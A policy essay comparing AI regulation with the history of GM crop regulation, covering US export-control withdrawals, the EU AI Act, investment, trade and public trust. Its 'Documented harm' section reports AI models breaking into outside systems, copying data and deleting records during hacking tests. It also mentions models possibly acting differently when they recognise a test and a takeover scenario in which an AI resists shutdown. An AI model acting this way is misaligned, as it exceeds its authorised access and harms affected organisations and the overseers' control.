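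This trigger is product-based because it depends on what the model can do. The EU looks first at a model's training and the United States at the finished model, so the old labels for GM crops fit quite well. But officials cannot apply the American test without access to the model, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary system will have gaps if major developers refuse to take part.

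On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) says the measure banned foreigners from using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

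The legal basis was uncertain. An essay for the Harvard Law Review calls the export rules a strained fit. The essay notes that a Biden-era rule would have created an export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, came under pressure the same month. It first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of organisations that the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

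### Is this licensing?

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis published in October 2026 by the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The government had still not published its framework by then, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether developers could also share them with foreign governments. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, says that officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and that it is voluntary "in name only". The campaign group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

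The criticism comes from more than one political side. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think-tank on the right, argued in June that the order had created involuntary licensing, citing Fable and GPT-5.6. An article in Just Security explains that the government could not openly impose compulsory licensing without authority from an existing law, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress.

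The order's denial is legally correct, since a developer that releases a model without asking does not break the order. But any developer that saw Anthropic lose its best products overnight has a strong reason to ask first. The FDA's voluntary consultations on GM food work similarly, but the FDA publishes its policy and a list of completed consultations, while the public cannot read the framework for AI developers.

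"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of how the United States treats the few AI models with the strongest cyber abilities, though the evidence is mainly two cases from one month. Companies can release other AI products in the American market without federal clearance.

*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think-tank AEI, warned that vetting models would move the United States towards the EU's approach. The proposal would go further than the EU on this point. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to notify the Commission and manage the risks, but not to give officials time to test a model before its release.

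### Did European rules spread abroad?

The EU's GM rules influenced farmers and governments far outside Europe. In 2022, before the EU adopted the AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that parts of it would spread too. They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies sell the EU version of a product elsewhere, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law.

They expected companies to use EU versions of their products elsewhere when the European market was too large to abandon and separate versions were expensive to maintain. They thought this particularly likely for medical devices, some software for managing workers and some legal technology, and less likely for credit scoring and government systems, which tend to differ from country to country.

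Most of this forecast can't be tested yet, because the high-risk duties won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The evidence on general-purpose models is ambiguous. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models in 2025, and they have little reason to keep a less carefully tested version for other markets. But all three had published safety policies before the code existed, so the EU may have reinforced their practices more than it created them.

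Some governments have passed laws that resemble the Act. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets extra duties for "high-impact" uses, and Colorado's law takes a similar approach. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the United States was less likely than China to copy the EU. Their view has proved right at federal level but not in every state.

Siegmann and Anderljung also expected American rules to have less influence abroad than European ones, because the United States was unlikely to pass stricter legislation, and Congress has not done so. But the June 2026 ban on foreign users meant that an American official could decide whether Europeans had access to a leading model. Siegmann and Anderljung were writing about companies that adapt their products to foreign rules, and did not consider a government that stops its own companies from serving foreigners.

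### Where the split recurs and where it has reversed

The split repeats most clearly in the form of the law. For AI, as for GM crops, the EU wrote a special law, while the US federal government relied on powers that Congress had created for other purposes. The older American laws fitted badly, since Congress had written the one used for GM crops to deal with plant pests and the one used for AI to deal with exports.

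Europe and the United States have swapped roles in who blocks products and how. Between 1998 and 2004, European governments kept new GM crops off the market without a formal ban, while American agencies followed published procedures. In 2026 the United States blocked two AI models for 19 days under criteria it had not published. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model, but only under powers set out in the AI Act. When the AI Office acts against a system that a company has built on its own model, it must first send the company its preliminary findings and later publish its decision. The company can challenge that decision in court.

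Both sides have also changed position since early 2025. The EU has postponed its most burdensome duties, and Washington has gone from revoking Biden's reporting rules to testing models before release. But they still focus on different risks, so they are not simply converging. The federal measures address cyberattacks and national security, and don't protect a job applicant rejected by a biased system. The EU Act covers that applicant, but it lets a company release a model with dangerous cyber abilities without waiting for officials to test it. This fits Wiener and Rogers's finding that the strictness of regulation depends more on the risk than on the continent.

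## How does AI differ from GM crops in ways that matter for regulation?

AI differs from GM crops in at least eight ways that matter to a regulator. Several make caution more valuable, while others increase its downsides or make it harder to enforce.

### Documented harm

Researchers have traced no illness to an approved GM food in three decades, whereas AI developers have reported their own models doing things nobody authorised. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August, among records that the first search had missed. All four occurred in tests of hacking ability. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected.

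OpenAI had published 19 cases of AI misbehaviour by mid-October, most of them from May or June, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The latest four all happened in June, but OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. By 26 September it had warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own (TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026).

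Anthropic reports break-ins, copied data and some deleted records, but no injuries. The models ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. However, its pre-release checks had not indicated that misbehaviour could be this severe. When Anthropic recreated part of the worst incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. OpenAI reports a larger improvement in a similar test, from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. These results may not carry over to real systems, because a model may act differently when it recognises a test.

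The incidents strengthen the case for regulation, though not specifically for precaution, which concerns harm that nobody has yet demonstrated. A government can justify requiring isolated test environments and quick incident reports by citing what has already happened. Current rules do not clearly require either. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not cover events like these. OpenAI discloses them under a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it adopted in September.

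### The worst case

The harms from GM crops that biologists could describe in detail were limited, such as a new allergy, resistant weeds or fewer farmland birds. Some leading AI researchers consider human extinction from AI a real possibility. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, told the BBC in December 2024 that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of it within thirty years. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the risk of extinction below 0.01%, lower than the risk from an asteroid.

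Surveys also show wide disagreement. Druzin and colleagues cite one from 2022 in which over a third of the researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. They also say these respondents put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10% or more, but that figure comes from a separate survey. About half the respondents to that survey gave odds of at least 10% for an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, and the median answer was 5%. Only about one in six of those invited replied, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to do so.

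In the usual argument for an AI catastrophe, AI systems speed up the development of their successors until those successors are more capable than the people supervising them. One such system then pursues a goal its developers did not intend and prevents anyone from switching it off.

There is now some evidence for the beginning of that sequence. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, examined Anthropic's research in October 2026. According to the AI writer Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks full self-improvement this soon would probably kill everyone. Outsiders cannot properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR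 had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

There is much less evidence for the later steps. In its four incidents, Anthropic found that models recklessly pursued the task they had been given. It found no goals beyond that task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy because there are no past cases or tested theory to base them on. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, which would leave time to correct mistakes. They also warn that restricting powerful models to a few companies could make society more fragile.

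The disagreement greatly affects how large the harm must be to justify delay. Under the rule for delay, a five-year wait with an even chance of revealing the danger is worthwhile at Hinton's lower figure of 10% if the harm exceeds 100 years of lost benefits. At 0.01%, the harm would have to exceed 100,000 years of lost benefits. Extinction might be that harmful, depending on how one values future generations. The worst case is therefore a strong reason for precaution, unless the true probability is practically zero or regulators would learn nothing from the delay.

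### Speed

A GM trait takes more than a decade to reach the market and then stays the same. MON810 is still the maize that regulators assessed in the 1990s, so every harvest adds evidence about the same product. Evidence about an AI model goes out of date quickly. By the time Anthropic published its analysis of the four incidents, it already had newer models that behaved differently.

METR measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 this doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). For the latest models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks. The growth over any period is

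growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time in months)

The length of tasks AI can complete grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. The EU recently postponed its duties for listed high-risk uses of AI by 16 months. If the faster trend continues, task length will grow about 22-fold during the postponement.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their level. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous author, reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

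Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) shows how hard it is to set expectations from such figures. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too low. But the estimate's margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. In November METR's highest figure, measured on harder tasks, was 27 hours, close to the original forecast.

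Progress is also less impressive on ordinary work, where success is harder to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though the best recent models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, as Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times the real figure for OpenAI and 41 times the real figure for Google.

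Regulators therefore should not read the time horizon as a measure of how much work AI can take over. Even allowing for this, models change far faster than crops do. This speed is a reason to act early, because there may be little time between the first sign of a danger and its spread. It also makes the usual tools of precaution less effective. If a safety review took three and a half years, as it did for maize 1507, the developer would have replaced the model long before it was approved, and regulators would have to revise any fixed threshold often.

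### Benefit to users

GM traits mainly helped farmers, while more than a billion people use AI directly. ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to OpenAI.

This is a reason not to delay AI, because more people would lose something they value and would notice the loss. It also makes AI more like the medical uses of genetic engineering, which Europeans accepted in the 1990s because they could see their benefits. But if a government delays the next model, users keep the current ones and forgo only the improvement, which may be small for someone drafting emails and large for a scientist. AI also affects people who don't use it. A job applicant rejected by a hiring system had no more choice in the matter than a shopper faced with unlabelled GM food.

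### Generality

Most GM crops have one or two engineered traits, and their developers know what each is for. OpenAI offers one model, GPT-6 Astra, for browsing, programming, cybersecurity, science and office work, and customers will find other uses for it.

That makes a safety assessment before sale much less informative. EFSA could compare T25 maize with conventional maize and concentrate on the differences. A new AI model has no conventional counterpart with a long safety record, and nobody can test every use. Anthropic acknowledged that it had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality. That situation exposed the problem, and an official reviewer working from a standard list of tests would probably have missed it too.

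Because a general-purpose AI model has so many uses, regulators have more reason to worry about what they have not tested and to doubt that a single approval is enough. Rejecting the model also means giving up more benefits. A government that rejects a herbicide-tolerant maize loses one way of controlling weeds. If it rejects a general-purpose model for its hacking ability, it also loses the model's medical and scientific uses, unless the developer can block the dangerous uses separately.

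### Borders

Customs officers can hold a shipload of grain while a laboratory tests it. This control is imperfect because seeds reproduce and are easy to smuggle. Brazilian farmers grew GM soybeans from Argentina illegally for years before their government first allowed the sale of a harvest in 2003. Model weights are even easier to move, because anyone who has them can send a copy over the internet. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but Italians could still download the weights of its main model from public websites.

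A model that runs only on its developer's computers is easier to control than one whose weights have been published. In June 2026, for example, the United States made Anthropic withdraw two such models. Training a leading model also takes thousands of specialised chips, which customs officers can stop. Governments therefore have the most control before a developer publishes the weights and very little afterwards.

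An AI model running in one country can cause harm in another. OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with their own posts. The EU code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but this case did not clearly fit either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

The EU could keep most GM crops out of its fields whatever Americans planted. A European ban on an AI model would protect Europeans much less if the model remained available elsewhere, because models are easy to copy. This makes purely national bans harder to justify. It also adds to the case for caution before anyone publishes the weights of a dangerous model, since nobody can recall them.

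### Rivalry

Governments competed over GM crops for exports and jobs. With AI they also compete for military and intelligence advantages, so a government that delays AI development may fear for its country's security as well as its income. This fear delayed the American order on testing AI models in 2026. In 2023 industry figures had called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models, but none followed. Druzin and colleagues write that Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba have since intensified the competition.

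The EU did not need an agreement with its competitors to keep GM maize out of its fields, but with AI, rivalry weakens the case for one country to delay alone. This argument has limits, because China regulates AI too. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public, though officials concentrate on political content. A race can also make AI more dangerous if each side cuts back on testing to keep up. Anthropic says it supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing the development of the most capable models, which would slow competitors together.

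### Who gives the warnings

Most warnings about GM crops came from campaigners, while the companies that sold the seed vouched for its safety. Some of the warnings about AI come from its developers. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The contrast is weaker over a longer period. In 1974 leading molecular biologists publicly asked their colleagues to postpone some genetic engineering experiments until they understood the risks. By the time companies began selling GM seed, most had concluded that the danger was small. Experts' early alarm about their own field can therefore prove exaggerated. However, the biologists changed their minds after gathering evidence, and AI researchers have not reached a similar agreement.

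AI companies may also gain from warning about the dangers of their technology. Talk of extinction makes their products seem powerful, and strict rules can burden smaller competitors, a motive critics also saw in Monsanto. University researchers have less to gain from such rules, so their warnings deserve more weight than the companies'. The warnings modestly strengthen the case for precaution because they come from people who know the technology well, but they cannot replace evidence about the risk.

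### Which differences damage the comparison most

A difference between AI and GM crops weakens the comparison if it could make a decision that is sensible for crops a bad one for AI. By that standard, the eight differences rank as follows.

| Rank | Difference | Effect on the case for precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worst case | Strengthens it greatly if the risk is real |
| 2 | Speed | Favours early action but weakens fixed rules and long reviews |
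| 3 | Borders | Weakens national bans but favours caution before weights are public |
| 4 | Rivalry | Weakens delay by one country alone |
| 5 | Generality | Favours caution but makes a single approval less useful |
| 6 | Documented harm | Strengthens the case for regulation of any kind |
| 7 | Benefit to users | Weakens the case for delay |
| 8 | Who gives the warnings | Strengthens it modestly |

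The most important difference is the worst case, because people could survive and correct a mistake with GM crops. Americans ate the crops, researchers looked for illness, and Europe could have changed course at any time. If a mistake with AI could be irreversible, the good outcome with GM food offers no reassurance. For anyone who accepts LeCun's estimate, this difference largely disappears, and the speed of change becomes the most important one. Speed matters a great deal on either view, because crop regulators could gather decades of evidence about a product that did not change.

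Borders and rivalry are the next most important differences, because they limit what a single government can achieve, however good its rules are. AI's generality matters less, because regulators can still test for particular dangers, such as hacking ability, even if they cannot test everything. Documented harm and the benefit to users change the values in the calculation but not the method, and medicines already offer a model for products that have both. The source of the warnings matters least, because it does not affect how large the danger is.

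## Which lessons from GM crops hold for AI?

People have drawn opposite lessons for AI from the history of GM crops. Some conclude that governments should regulate how people use AI but not the technology itself. Others want a regulator to license the technology, and some campaigners hope for a moratorium on AI like the European one on GM crops.

All of them argue from a single history, a problem that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also raises in its review of writing that compares AI with nuclear weapons. One case is a poor basis for a general rule, but it can still warn policymakers about mistakes to avoid. GM crops can serve that purpose, and AI rules have now existed long enough for some of the warnings to be checked against events.

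### A political parallel

Andrew Grotto, a security scholar at Stanford University, made an early comparison between GM crops and AI in *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* (2019). It opens by describing a technology that could be either one. Companies, most of them American, have developed it with help from government research money. It promises longer lives and less poverty, and most scientists and policy elites consider it safe. But a few commentators warn of planet-wide catastrophe, and it has long been a villain in science fiction.

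The description suggests that Europe might again resist a largely American technology that experts had vouched for. It fits AI less well than it did in 2019, because many AI researchers now have reservations about the technology.

Supporters of a pause in AI development see the European campaigns as a model. Campaigners won the moratorium only about three years after the first shipments of GM soybeans, and most of their protests were small. Some campaigners also destroyed trial plots, which made research more expensive and probably contributed to the fall in European field trials.

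AI campaigners lack the two sources of leverage that mattered most in the 1990s. Supermarkets dropped GM ingredients because they feared losing customers, but AI has no comparable gatekeeper. Many AI products are free, people use them for thousands of purposes, and investors are willing to cover developers' losses for years. EU governments also do not vote on individual AI models, so a few of them cannot block a model the way five blocked GM crops in 1999.

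AI campaigners do have some advantages. Leading researchers in the field share their concern. Artists and writers who object to AI companies' use of their work are possible allies, although many of them want payment or consent rather than a pause.

The moratorium shows that a determined minority can stop a technology, but not whether it should. Later research did not support the campaigners' fears about eating GM food.

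### Rules for uses or for the technology

In *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a 2025 Microsoft podcast, Sullivan, Charo and Kluttz discuss what AI regulators could learn from gene editing. Alta Charo, a law professor who has advised the FDA, separates hazards from risks. A hazard is something that can go wrong, such as an edit in the wrong place. The risk also depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be, which varies with the use. A mistake in a lifelong change to a patient matters more than the same mistake in a laboratory dish. Charo therefore favours the American approach, which she sums up as "we don't regulate genome editing; we regulate the things that use genome editing."

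Charo's summary is simpler than American practice. The Department of Agriculture's rules covered many plants because of how developers had made them, and Charo describes university biosafety committees that review experiments because they use recombinant DNA. She also acknowledges that a product can fall between agencies. Officials took a long time to decide which agency was responsible for mosquitoes that scientists had edited so that they could not spread dengue fever. The damage from dicamba had a similar cause.

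Charo's principle works well for AI in hiring or lending, where the harm depends on what the employer or bank does with the system. It works less well for abilities that a model has before anyone applies it to a particular task. A law that applied only to finished applications would not have covered the break-ins by Claude models during Anthropic's tests.

Daniel Kluttz, who oversees sensitive uses of AI at Microsoft, calls Charo's comments "music to my ears". His team reviews a system more closely if its use could affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, cause serious injury or infringe human rights.

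Microsoft has a commercial interest in this approach because it sells access to general-purpose models, and rules on uses would place more of the burden on customers such as hospitals and banks. But Kluttz also says the analogy is not exact, because AI has separate layers for models, platforms and applications. In practice, Microsoft controls the technology as well as its uses, since it restricts who may use some of its riskier AI services before it knows every application.

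The choice also depends on how people see the technology. Microsoft's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* explains that some people regard gene editing in farming as a continuation of breeding, while others see a new technology and ask whose interests it serves. AI divides people in much the same way, and more evidence about a particular product may not settle the argument.

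Bronwyn Howell, an economist who writes for the think-tank AEI, reaches a conclusion similar to Charo's with a different argument. In AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), she argues that the EU AI Act relies on methods designed for older, more predictable AI systems. Generative AI can produce results that nobody foresaw, and people then use them in societies that are just as hard to predict. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), she concludes that no assessment before sale can prevent harm that nobody can anticipate. She writes that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and that rules should address specific uses.

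Howell's point about foresight is sound, as the hacking incidents show. But it does not clearly favour rules for specific uses, because legislators have to foresee those uses too. It is a better argument for monitoring products after release and being able to withdraw them. Howell also makes the Act sound more precautionary than it is by describing a rigorous approval process for high-risk systems, when most companies will assess their own systems. She also counts a proposed AI liability directive as part of the regime, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

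Howell's willingness to learn from harm is reasonable for a biased hiring tool, but not for a model that could do irreversible damage.

### Licensing AI on the Australian model

Australia offers a third model. Its Gene Technology Act took effect in June 2001 and created an independent regulator. Nobody may make, breed, supply or possess a GM organism unless the activity is licensed or falls into a permitted category, such as exempt or low-risk work. The process used to make an organism determines whether the Act applies, and the regulator considers only risks to people and the environment, not economic benefits.

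Powles and Yusoff, in *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years*, propose a system for AI similar to Australia's for gene technology. They say the gene technology regulator has succeeded because it has a single mission, expert committees protect its assessments from lobbying, and the public can comment before it allows a release into the environment. They contrast this with AI laws that try to protect the public and promote the industry at once, and that let companies judge their own risks.

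In a longer article in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, Yusoff examines whether the model could handle the number of AI products. From 2001 to 2025 the Australian regulator assessed 944 applications for the two main types of licence, or about 39 a year. There were also nearly 15,000 low-risk projects, about 625 a year, most of which went through 231 local committees at universities and companies. The government estimates that 650 AI companies are headquartered in Australia. If each released or significantly changed two products a year, that would mean 1,300 reviews a year, not counting foreign companies.

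Yusoff proposes starting with health care and letting committees inside hospitals and companies do much of the work. This would make the numbers manageable, but it would give up some of the independence from AI providers that Powles and Yusoff value.

The two articles also differ on innovation. Powles and Yusoff write that gene regulation saved innovation rather than stopping it. Yusoff concedes that the same approach would probably curb innovation and the uptake of AI, but argues that this should be accepted in a law meant to protect rights. One of Yusoff's examples supports the concession. In 2011 Australia dropped the licence requirement for many trials of gene-modified cell therapies, and experts credit the change with attracting trials to the country, so the licences had presumably been discouraging some.

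Australia's experience with GM crops raises another doubt, because politics still delayed the crops after independent experts had kept it out of the safety assessment. In 2003 the regulator cleared GM canola, a type of rapeseed, for planting, but the main canola-growing states blocked it for years, mostly to protect export markets.

The Australian government did not adopt the idea. In 2024 it proposed ten compulsory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, but its national AI plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws.

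### Did strict rules drive AI development away?

Commercial development of GM crops largely left Europe after the rules tightened there. AI investment is now far larger in the United States than in Europe, and critics of the AI Act also blame regulation for this gap.

American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times as much as in China, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In generative AI, the United States invested far more than China and Europe combined. American companies produced 50 notable models that year and Chinese companies 30 (The Next Web, 2026). European start-ups in all areas of technology received about a seventh as much investment as American ones in 2026 (Saillofest, *L'écart d'investissement dans les start-ups technologiques se creuse*, 2026).

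But European investment has grown while the AI Act has been taking effect. Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges* (2026) reports figures from Atomico, a venture capital firm with an interest in attracting money to the sector. Dina (2026), in *AI startups drive Europe's best funding quarter in four years*, credits AI companies with much of the recent growth. The French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Investment might still have grown faster without the Act.

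The timing also weakens the case against the Act. Its main duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, so any effect they have had so far must come from companies preparing for them or avoiding Europe in advance. The American lead is much older than the Act. Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up that was then Europe's most prominent AI laboratory, in 2014, seven years before the Commission proposed the Act.

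China is also hard for the theory to explain. It requires security assessments for many chatbots, yet it produces far more leading models than the EU. It also has less private AI investment than the EU, according to Science|Business' *State of AI 2025*. So neither strict rules nor a shortage of private capital can explain the whole pattern, and China's government support and large home market probably matter too.

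Philip Meissner, a management professor, argues against the Act in ESCP Business School's *Can Europe regulate AI without falling behind?* (2026). He is more concerned about how many companies use AI than about who builds the leading models. Only about one in five EU businesses uses it, and he says many are unsure what the law allows and consult their lawyers before their engineers.

Legal uncertainty may well discourage some companies, but differences in skills, wealth and industry evidently matter a great deal. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, about 42% of businesses in Denmark used AI in 2025, compared with about 5% in Romania, although both countries are subject to the same AI Act.

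Meissner also blames energy, which he says is the largest cost of AI and can be twice as expensive in Europe as in the United States. He probably overstates its importance for building models. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that energy made up only 2% to 6% of the cost of developing the most advanced models, and that the rest went on chips, other equipment and staff. Access to power still affects where companies can put data centres. Csernatoni (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think-tank, argues that Europe needs more investment and its own digital infrastructure rather than weaker rules.

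The clearest drawback so far is delay. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after their American launch, and Meta's AI assistant arrived there around the same time after a longer delay. However, Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms, and Meta's delay followed objections from privacy regulators. Neither company was waiting for approval under the AI Act. The delays were also much shorter than the one for maize 1507, which has lasted a quarter of a century.

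The AI Act also gives companies less reason to leave Europe than the GM rules did. A seed company could not test or sell many of its products in Europe, so it had little reason to keep its researchers there. The AI Act applies to products sold in the EU wherever the developer is based, so a French company that moves to California still has to comply if it wants European customers. The Act also exempts research and most testing before release.

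Strict rules do not always drive an industry away. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held a hearing on recombinant DNA research. A local board then met twice a week through the autumn, and in February 1977 the city adopted rules stricter than the federal guidelines. Cambridge became a leading centre of biotechnology, as *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts in Issues in Science and Technology. Its universities deserve much of the credit, and the rules covered laboratories, not sales. But researchers had an answer within months and knew what the rules required.

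*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that early regulation can give a country a strategic advantage, citing the influence of the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety and the public institutes that followed. That influence is diplomatic, and it doesn't show that regulating early leads to commercial success.

The lesson that strict rules drive development away therefore only partly holds. European rules have delayed some products and may have made some businesses hesitate, but there is little evidence that the AI Act has driven development out of Europe. A stronger test will come when the high-risk duties apply.

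### Trade conflict without contaminated cargoes

This lesson holds for AI, since divergent rules have again led to conflict between the EU and the United States, but the conflict takes a different form. Because software does not mix in transit as grain does, a company can sell one version in Europe and another elsewhere. European rules therefore do not shut American developers out of the market by accident.

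The pressure comes instead from the American government, which objects to what the rules cost its companies. President Trump has said EU action against American technology companies could amount to "a form of taxation". In August 2025 he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies. That December the US Trade Representative warned that European service companies might face fees or restrictions in return, and named Mistral among them. These complaints were mostly about laws on online platforms, competition and digital taxes, and less about the AI Act.

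The WTO is less useful now than when the United States brought its complaint about GM crops there. Its appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so a government that loses a case can stall it by appealing.

Threats may also have achieved more than the WTO ruling did. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that commentators saw the Trump administration's influence in the Commission's announcement that it would revise the AI Act. Civil society groups such as Access Now and European Digital Rights warned that giving in to this pressure could undermine protections they had worked hard to win.

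American pressure cannot be the only cause. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The technical standards were also late. On GM crops, by contrast, European voters and retailers opposed what Washington wanted, and the EU conceded very little.

The United States can also restrict trade itself, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Nothing similar happened in the dispute over GM crops.

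### Do stricter AI rules earn more trust?

Europeans' trust in biotechnology regulation rose after the GM rules tightened, but their support for GM food kept falling. The comparable evidence on AI comes from a single international survey, which can't show changes over time.

In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned or more excited. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, as were half of Italians and nearly half of Greeks, who live under the EU's AI Act. Only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned, and their country's AI law had not yet taken effect. Concern in these four countries did not match how strict their rules were.

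Trust in regulators differs more. In the typical country in Pew's survey, 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively and 37% trusted the United States. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own government to regulate AI and 47% did not. But only 22% of Greeks trusted their own country to do so.

The EU's lead fits the idea that strict rules earn trust, but there are other possible explanations. Few people know what the AI Act requires, and most of its obligations had not taken effect when the survey was taken. Some respondents may simply have been giving their opinion of the EU or of the American president.

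Distrust may also come before regulation. *How Distrust is Driving Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the European Union* (Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer, 2024) describes regulation in five phases: laissez-faire, awareness, politicisation, regulation and cool-off. If distrust leads to regulation, opinion on AI is as hard to interpret as European opinion on GM food.

Issues in Science and Technology credits public participation, not just strict rules, with building trust in Cambridge. Residents questioned the scientists and helped write the rules. This explanation is plausible, and Powles and Yusoff admire something similar in Australia, but no one measured trust before and after the hearings.

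The GM lesson that strict rules do not by themselves win acceptance holds for AI so far, since Italians and Greeks remain about as worried about AI as Americans are. Whether strict AI rules make people trust the regulator more is still unknown. Testing this would require repeated surveys in the same countries after the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems begin.

### Large companies and the writing of the rules

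High approval costs gave large seed companies an advantage over small ones, and AI rules can have a similar effect. Meissner notes that a huge company can hire ten lawyers to deal with compliance, while a small one struggles. In a 2021 study for the Commission, the research institute CEPS estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay about €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. The lower figure is 19% of annual sales for a company with €1 million in sales and about 0.02% for one with €1 billion.

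The AI Act reduces this effect in ways that the GM rules did not. It allows simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines for small companies, and its duties for models with systemic risk fall mostly on the richest developers. The lesson about size therefore applies much less to the most powerful models, but it still holds for high-risk uses such as hiring software, where a start-up faces many of the same requirements as a large company.

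Large companies also have more opportunity to shape the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, calculated in 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million two years earlier. These figures cover all digital policy, and spending does not prove influence, since seed companies also lobbied hard in Europe and lost.

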